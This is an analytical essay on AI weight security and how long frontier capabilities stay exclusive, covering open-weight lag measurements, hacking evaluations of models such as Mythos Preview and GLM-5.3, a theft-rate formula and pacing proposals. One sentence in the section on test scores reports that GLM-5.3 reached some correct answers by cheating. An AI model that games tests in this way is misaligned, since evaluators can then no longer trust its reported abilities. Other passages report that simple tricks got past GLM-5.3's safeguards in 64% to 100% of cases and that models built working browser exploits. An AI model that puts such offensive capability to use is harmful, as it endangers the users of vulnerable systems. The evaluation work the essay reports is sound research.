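The higher security levels would change how a laboratory operates. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), Rosen says companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information, all of which could slow model development. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, but others called this unnecessary or unworkable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that protecting research findings as well as weights from states might require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work. Researchers would also see less of one another's work, so they might repeat experiments that had already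 failed elsewhere in the company.

A company also cannot put this security in place quickly. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written with help from frontier laboratories and government partners, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and specialised hardware. A developer that waits until it has a model that attackers would make a top priority to steal will have started too late.

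Whether a company should adopt stronger security depends partly on how much it would lose in a theft. Suppose it is six months ahead of its rivals, and stronger security would slow its research by 10%. It would lose about 1.2 months of its lead each year. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the security is worth having only if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by at least 20 percentage points (1.2 divided by 6). On the estimate above, the chance may already be below 20%. A measure that slows research by 2% needs to lower the chance by only four points. A company thinking only of its lead would therefore adopt the measures that slow research a little and skip the ones that slow it a lot, which is roughly what the leading developers have done.

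This calculation leaves out the harm a stolen model could do to everyone else. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that market forces won't produce enough security, even though companies have strong reasons to protect their property. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A requirement would also help with the competitive problem, at least within the United States, because no company would lose ground to domestic rivals by obeying. Rosen wants the government to help by sharing classified threat assessments and specialised expertise.

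Sceptics have questioned whether weights are dangerous enough to justify such measures. In 2023 a Stanford policy brief found only limited evidence that publishing weights added to the risks from existing technology, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. That evidence is out of date, because the brief discussed models such as Llama 2, which were far less capable than today's. But a version of the argument still applies. According to the blog ai.rud.is, the open-weight GLM-5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5 at hacking, though an American official had said in June, before GLM-5.3 came out, that nothing else on the market matched Mythos. If the blog is right, stealing Mythos would give a hostile state little that it couldn't already download. Expensive security is therefore worth most while a model is well ahead of anything freely available.

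## How long has a frontier AI capability stayed exclusive?

A developer can lose its lead even if nobody steals its weights, because rivals may distil its models, hire its staff or find the same methods themselves. Researchers can compare models' test scores and release dates to measure how long such leads last, even without knowing how rivals caught up.

### How to measure a lag

Researchers measure how far behind an open-weight model is by finding the earliest closed model that does as well on the same tests and counting the months between the two releases. This gap is similar to a working lag, because the count ends when an outsider has something that works. But the count starts when the closed model is released, which may be months after its developer first used it, and the outsider may never have obtained any of that developer's know-how.

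Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its May 2026 data, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scores 151.6. That is slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (149.7), released on 13 November 2025, but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released five days later, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind.

That figure is less exact than it looks, because Epoch AI's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of the interval, the first closed model to match it would be GPT-5, a lag of more than eight months. At the top, it would have beaten every earlier closed model in the data, so there would be no lag. The intervals for other models are lopsided in the same way, which suggests that the models share much of the error and that the lag is less uncertain than this range implies.

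### What the measurements show

Epoch AI used its index to estimate the average lag of the best open-weight models in October 2025. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) repeated the estimate for models released since January 2026. Epoch AI has also compared Chinese models with American ones. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, gives separate results for overall ability and for hacking in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

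Other measurements each cover one subject. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate hacking index from Epoch AI to place GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of how well models understand photos of half-built IKEA furniture. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the lag in days.

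| Who measured it | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models with the best models, overall | 3 months on average |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Best open-weight models with the best closed ones, overall | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models with American ones, overall | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models | 6 months overall, 4 for hacking |
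| AISI, most of 2025 | Open-weight models with closed ones, hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models with closed ones, furniture | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo with closed models | 93 days and 177 days |

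Most of these lags are between three and ten months, whereas rivals in older industries typically needed three or four years to release a copy. The Chinese average is longer than the open-weight average partly because it goes back to 2023, when the best open-weight models came from Meta and Chinese developers were further behind.

The lag shows no clear trend. Epoch AI's estimate for open-weight models rose by a month between October 2025 and May 2026, while AISI's estimate for hacking fell. It is also unclear whether open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in other subjects. CAISI found a shorter lag for hacking than overall, but Epoch AI's figures suggest the opposite. Timing may partly explain this. Closed models became much better at hacking in April 2026, and until an open-weight developer matches such a jump, its lag grows by a month every month.

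Most of these measurements describe only the best open-weight model available. By Raschka's two figures, Amazon's Ergo was almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro, although it came out weeks later.

### Short tasks and long attacks

AISI used two kinds of test in July. The first was a set of 70 short hacking tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen suit somebody with a technical background but little security experience, and eight are for specialists with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

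On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. In the network attack it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled.

DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. In the network attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been the best closed model at hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on long attacks, although seven months is the top of AISI's overall range.

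Long attacks magnify small differences in reliability. A model that succeeds at each step 99% of the time has a 72% chance of completing 32 steps without a failure. At 97% per step, the chance is 38%. On a short task, the same two models would perform almost equally well. Real models can retry a failed step, but they can also lose track of the task. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI also has far fewer network exercises than short tasks, so it treats the longer lag as weaker evidence.

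Lower prices partly make up for lower ability. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though this wouldn't help if every attempt stalled at the same step.

### Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it off general sale because of its hacking ability. Selected organisations used it to find flaws in important software so that the flaws could be fixed before attackers had a similar model. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step network attack, doing so in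 three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

OpenAI soon had such a model too. It released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Mythos Preview, and AISI counts both models' improvements in hacking among the largest it has seen. CAISI tested both with some of their safeguards off. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of a set of hacking puzzles, and Mythos Preview solved 65.6%. But on ExploitBench, which gives a model known flaws in the Chrome browser and measures how much control it can gain through them, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. GLM-5.2, then probably the best open-weight model, scored 21.4%.

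Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason for such a delay before, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to look for security flaws in practice environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that, in Z.ai's own tests, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol there but trailed both on ExploitBench. These results suggest that GLM-5.3 had caught up further in finding flaws than in exploiting them.

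GLM-5.3 was announced 129 days after Mythos Preview, and its weights were due 143 days after, or about four months and three weeks. How long Mythos Preview's hacking ability stayed exclusive depends on whether GLM-5.3 really matched it.

Anthropic's researchers thought GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported on 29 September, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that both models were strong at building complete, working attacks without human help. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, called the two models a near match.

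Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has campaigned against Chinese distillation, so it had reasons to stress the danger. But Epoch AI's researchers also got GLM-5.3 to build working attacks. Fixes for flaws in the Firefox browser become public before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim.

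Other tests put GLM-5.3 further behind:

- Barry's lag of six to seven months places it level with the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview.
- The security firm Irregular found that it could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).
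- Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Doubling GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score would give about 43%, which is slightly above GPT-5.5 but well below Mythos Preview. This is a rough guide, since scores on different tests needn't rise together.

An open-weight model caught up on long attacks later in the year. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes three new network exercises with stronger defences than the old ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on them as Mythos 5, which came out in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, a lag of four to five months. AISI calls it the first open-weight model to reach this level, so Z.ai's claim in August that GLM-5.3 rivalled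 Mythos 5 was probably too strong, at least for long attacks.

So there are at least three reasonable answers to how long Mythos Preview's abilities stayed exclusive. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that Mythos 5 is at least as good at long attacks as Mythos Preview was.

| What stopped being exclusive | Which model ended it | Time since 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One company's lead in hacking | GPT-5.5 | 16 days |
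| Building complete attacks without human help | GLM-5.3, once its weights were public | Nearly 5 months |
| Carrying out long attacks on networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro, once its weights were public | About 7 months |

### Why the real gap may be larger

Open-weight models tend to look further behind on tests that their developers haven't seen. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about six percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, but 36 points behind on PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language. Developers can train on public problems, sometimes by accident because the web pages they collect include the answers. But PortBench also involves a different kind of task, so some of the difference may reflect a real weakness.

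Easy tests can hide a gap between models. On one set of advanced school maths problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5%, both so close to the maximum that the scores barely show which model is better. A model can also score well by cheating. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 had reached some of its correct answers this way (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

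Release dates also understate closed developers' lead over open-weight models, because closed developers often keep stronger models in-house. Epoch AI's May data include a Google DeepMind mathematics system that is listed as unreleased and has no score. Suppose a closed developer finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and a rival finishes an equally good open-weight model in July and publishes it at once. The release dates are four months apart, but the first developer had the capability six months before anyone else. This example is fairly realistic, because American companies tend to test their models much longer before release.

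A lag is also complete only once an open-weight model has caught up. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so for 20 of the flaws on average. CAISI describes its results as preliminary. An average of completed lags would leave out this gap, however long it eventually lasted.

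AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models because it didn't adjust its set-up to get the best out of each one. Anyone who downloads the weights can make such adjustments or train the model further.

### What a lag can't tell us about its cause

Three developers could release models on the same date, four months behind the frontier and with identical test scores, even if one had trained on a closed model's answers, another had hired people who had built a closed model, and the third had run its own experiments.

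A very short lag can rule out some explanations. OpenAI could hardly have built GPT-5.5 by copying Mythos Preview in 16 days, particularly as few people had access to it. The two companies must have been working towards similar abilities for months, though staff who changed jobs may have carried ideas between them earlier. A lag of four or five months is long enough for any of the three routes.

Developers' own accounts are less informative than they seem. *GLM-5.3* quotes Z.ai as saying that every gain came from post-training, but that doesn't show where the ideas and data came from. Z.ai could have designed all the practice tasks itself, or used a closed model to write them and grade the answers.

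Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview are a partial test of how much copying matters. If open-weight developers caught up mainly by distilling the best model, keeping that model off the market should have lengthened the lag. They matched Mythos Preview in five to seven months, which is close to the usual lag for hacking. But they could still have collected answers from GPT-5.5, which went on sale in April, so the restrictions didn't cut them off from models of similar ability.

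A change in the pace of frontier progress may better show whether rivals are copying or working independently. If they mainly copy, and copying a new model takes about five months, they will stay about five months behind even when the frontier speeds up. If they work independently at a steady pace, their lag will grow. AISI said in December that the lag in hacking ability had broadly held since July, even though closed models had made large gains in the spring. This fits copying better than steady independent work, but open-weight developers could also have kept pace by using AI to speed up their own research.

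## How long could containment last, and what would it buy?

Better security protects a developer's lead against theft, but not against rivals who catch up by other means. How long it preserves that lead therefore depends on how soon rivals would catch up without stealing.

### Theft and catching up

Suppose rivals match a new capability after a lag of L years without stealing the weights, and thieves succeed at a constant yearly rate h. The chance that the weights are still safe after t years is e^(−ht). Adding up that chance over the whole period from 0 to L gives the expected exclusivity, which is how long, on average, the developer will be the only one with the capability:

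expected exclusivity = (1 − e^(−hL)) / h

When h is small, it is close to the yearly chance of theft. An h of 0.2 means an 18% chance of theft within a year, near the top of the 5% to 20% range guessed above for leading developers. An h of 2 means an 86% chance within a year and an average wait of six months before a theft. The inputs in the table are illustrative, although six months is a typical measured lag for open-weight models and three years is about how long rivals in older industries took to sell a copy.

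| Rivals' lag (L) | Theft rate (h) | Expected exclusivity | What perfect security would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.2 | 5.7 months | 9 days |
| 6 months | 2 | 3.8 months | 2.2 months |
| 12 months | 0.2 | 10.9 months | 1.1 months |
| 3 years | 0.2 | 27 months | 9 months |
| 3 years | 2 | 6 months | 30 months |

The nine days in the first row are the 9.5% chance of a theft before rivals catch up, multiplied by the average loss from such a theft, about three months of lead. With a three-year lag, the chance rises to 45% and the average loss to about 20 months. A longer lag gives thieves more time to succeed and the developer more to lose if they do. When hL is small, perfect security adds about hL²/2 years to the average lead, so doubling the lag roughly quadruples the benefit of perfect security.

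A country's lead is easier to steal than a company's because several companies may have the same capability, and a thief needs to succeed at only one of them. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If three American companies have equally good models and each faces an h of 0.2, the combined rate is 0.6, and a 12-month lead lasts nine months on average. Perfect security at all three would restore the missing three months, but at only one it would restore less than one month.

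### What the formula leaves out

A thief can take a model before its developer releases it. Suppose a developer finishes a model that rivals would need six months to match. If a spy copies it immediately, the developer never has the model to itself, and the spy is six months ahead of every rival that didn't steal it. The spy may also keep their access and take each new model as it appears, as Klaus Fuchs went on passing secrets for about seven years. The formula counts a break-in like that once, but the developer would lose its lead on every model until somebody noticed.

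The formula also leaves out what happens to the stolen copy. With enough chips, a thief can run thousands of copies. The thief can also sell the file or publish it. AISI points out that the developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them and improve the safeguards, but permanently loses these options once the weights are public.

Finally, the people who would steal a model may not be the ones who could build an equivalent. A criminal gang could probably never train a frontier model itself, but it usually has to wait only until somebody publishes an equally good open-weight model, which currently takes several months. If the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing their best models, the gang's wait could grow to years, and the three-year rows of the table would describe its position better than the six-month rows.

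All three omissions mean that security is worth more than the nine days in the first row. They also suggest that the average is a poor guide to the worst case, in which a hostile state gets an unreleased model that nobody else will match for months.

### How much better is a model that is six months newer?

METR's time horizon is one way to turn a lag into a difference in ability. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent should complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

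At that pace, a four-month lag means a difference in task length of a factor of 2^(4/3.6), or about 2.2, and a seven-month lag means a factor of about 3.8. If the best closed model could handle tasks that take an expert 24 hours, a rival four to seven months behind could handle tasks of about 6 to 11 hours. The nine days that perfect security adds in the first row amount to a difference of about 6% in task length.

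The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, which would widen the range of factors only to about 2.0 to 4.5. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

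However, multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always raise difficulty by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each multiple of task length, so the conversion should work better for today's models than it would have for models from a few years ago. The conversion still describes software tasks, and a rival's lag may be different in other subjects.

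### Early access for defenders

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 to give defenders a head start. It shared the model with dozens of organisations through Project Glasswing, whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, according to Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*.

The programme started with a long list of repairs. Anthropic said its tests had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including one in a 27-year-old operating system known for its security, and that 99% of them were still unfixed on 7 April. An investor in security companies told Goldstein that AI was helping to find flaws faster but "remediation still moves at human speed".

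If that is right, the value of a head start depends mostly on how fast organisations fix flaws. Suppose they fix 20% of the remaining flaws each month. After five months, roughly the time until Z.ai was due to publish the weights of GLM-5.3, they would have fixed 67%. Nine more days would raise that to 69%. If they fixed 30% a month instead, they would have fixed 83% after five months.

Even a year might not be long enough to fix the flaws in some systems. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, told Goldstein that power plants and water systems often go years without updates, because their parts have to keep working together and one failure can cause others. If operators fixed only 2% of the flaws a month, they would fix about 10% during a five-month head start. They would benefit more from disconnecting vulnerable machines or defending them better.

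The length of a head start is also hard to predict. At the time of the launch, OpenAI was reportedly about six months behind Anthropic, but 16 days later it released GPT-5.5. The short lead did less harm to the defenders than it could have, because GPT-5.5 was a closed model with safeguards, but anyone who had planned on six months without a competing model would have been badly wrong.

The best measure of Glasswing's success would be the share of the flaws it found that users had patched by the time similar open-weight models appeared. The number of flaws found is a poor measure, because a flaw that Anthropic knows about but nobody has fixed can still be exploited when another model finds it.

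### Using the lead to slow down

A developer that is ahead can also use its lead to delay its next model. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, or base training, by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company mainly wanted to secure the model's weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called it very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

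The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, expects the delay to have little effect on the pace of AI because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

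That estimate suggests that the delay does little to slow AI down, but that improving security this way sacrifices little progress. If the six weeks let Anthropic halve its theft rate from 0.2 to 0.1, the formula with a six-month lag gives about four more days of exclusivity, slightly more than the two or three days of progress lost. This comparison is rough because nobody has published an estimate of how much safer the weights will be. It also leaves out any benefit from better alignment.

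Amodei has also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. As an experiment, Anthropic has committed to wait 14 days. Two analyses estimate the effects:

| Waiting period | Who | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14 days | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
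| 60 to 90 days | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90 days | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60 days | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that the delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Their figures don't independently confirm Lifland's, because both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of how fast AI could speed up its own development.

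Restricting computing power might have a larger effect. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies shift most of their chips from making models more capable to serving customers and doing safety research. Companies would also disclose how they use their chips, and independent auditors would check the figures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay a runaway acceleration of AI progress by a year.

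A one-year delay would use up the American lead over China if Chinese developers kept up their present pace. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that Chinese developers would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal. The size of that slowdown depends on how much Chinese progress relies on copying. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and work at half speed for a year. Rivals who work independently would catch up by the end of the year, while rivals who only copy, and take six months to do so, would still be six months behind.

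Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time safety research needs. In the earlier essay that Gould and Bostock quote, Amodei argued that slowing down by even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, and so will probably require an agreement with China. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible to allow for negotiations. If they failed, Lifland would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

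Better security can't provide enough time on either view. Even if nobody stole weights, American companies would be only 6 to 12 months ahead. Amodei's plan also includes coordination with China on safety, which could provide more time than that.

### Arguments from textiles and silk

Hyperdimensional's *Unstable Diffusion* (2025), an essay republished by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, uses Britain's failure to keep its textile machines at home as an argument against controls on AI. It points out that the best British machines were difficult or illegal for other countries to buy, so American manufacturers could sell theirs abroad, even if they were worse at first, and improved them by making them on a large scale. The essay calls Britain's policy "surrender, disguised as protection and nationalism", but doubts that Britain had much choice, since people at the time saw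 textiles as vital to its economic and even military power.

This argument works better against cutting off foreign customers than against guarding weights. A foreign mill could not use a British spinning machine unless somebody shipped it there, but a foreign company can use a closed AI model without having its weights. A developer can therefore protect the weights and still keep its customers. The argument applies to orders like the one that shut off Fable and Mythos in June 2026.

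A reader commenting on Hyperdimensional offered silk as a counterexample, since China kept the method from the rest of the world for a thousand years. The reader thought controls succeed when a government imposes only those it can enforce. Although silk farming reached Korea and Japan long before Europe, the case still shows that some know-how can be kept from distant rivals for a very long time.

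Silk is a poor guide to AI because Europeans had no way of catching up without silkworms. When the lag L is practically unlimited, the formula reduces to 1/h, so a monopoly lasting an average of a thousand years requires a theft rate h of 0.001. A modern developer with the same theft rate and a six-month lag would have a capability to itself for six months, only a few days longer than with an h of 0.2.

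### Weights or chips?

*Policy on the AI Exponential* sets out Amodei's position that developers of advanced models should meet strong security standards for their weights. The best argument for this is that theft is irreversible and the stolen model could be far better than anything available to the public.

Another Hyperdimensional reader argued in 2025 that protecting weights hardly needed new rules, because companies already had good reasons to guard them, a model was out of date within about half a year, and open-weight models were nearly as good as closed ones. The formula supports this argument on average, since a company loses little from theft when rivals will soon catch up anyway. But it leaves out the harm to everyone else, and thieves can do a lot of harm with a stolen model in half a year.

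Goldstein expects attempts to contain AI to fail, because companies usually match one another's capabilities within months and code often leaks. For example, Anthropic accidentally published 512,000 lines of its code on 31 March 2026, though the code didn't include any model's weights. Months of exclusivity may still be worth having if defenders use them well.

Others would rely mainly on controlling hardware. The reader who cited silk thought the United States and its allies could keep their lead for at least ten years because they controlled the best chips and China's chip industry was far behind. Amodei also supports keeping the export controls on chips. Such controls could lengthen the lag, which appears far more valuable than stopping theft under the formula. At an h of 0.2, increasing the lag from 6 to 12 months adds more than five months of exclusivity, while perfect security adds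 nine days. A shortage of chips also limits how many copies of a stolen model a thief can run.

The two policies support each other. Once the lag is 12 months, perfect security is worth about 34 days instead of nine, so a government that holds back its rivals' hardware has more reason to protect the weights.

Critics in the same discussion doubted that the hardware advantage would last. One pointed out that the chips come from Taiwan, about 100 miles from the Chinese coast. Another said the semiconductor industry can change quickly. A third expected widening controls to make other countries look for domestic alternatives, as Britain's ban had done.

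It is also unclear how much chip controls can lengthen the lag. Chinese models have been only about seven months behind on average, despite the large American advantage in computing power. If distillation makes up for much of China's shortage of computing power, stopping fraudulent accounts might lengthen the lag more than further chip restrictions would.
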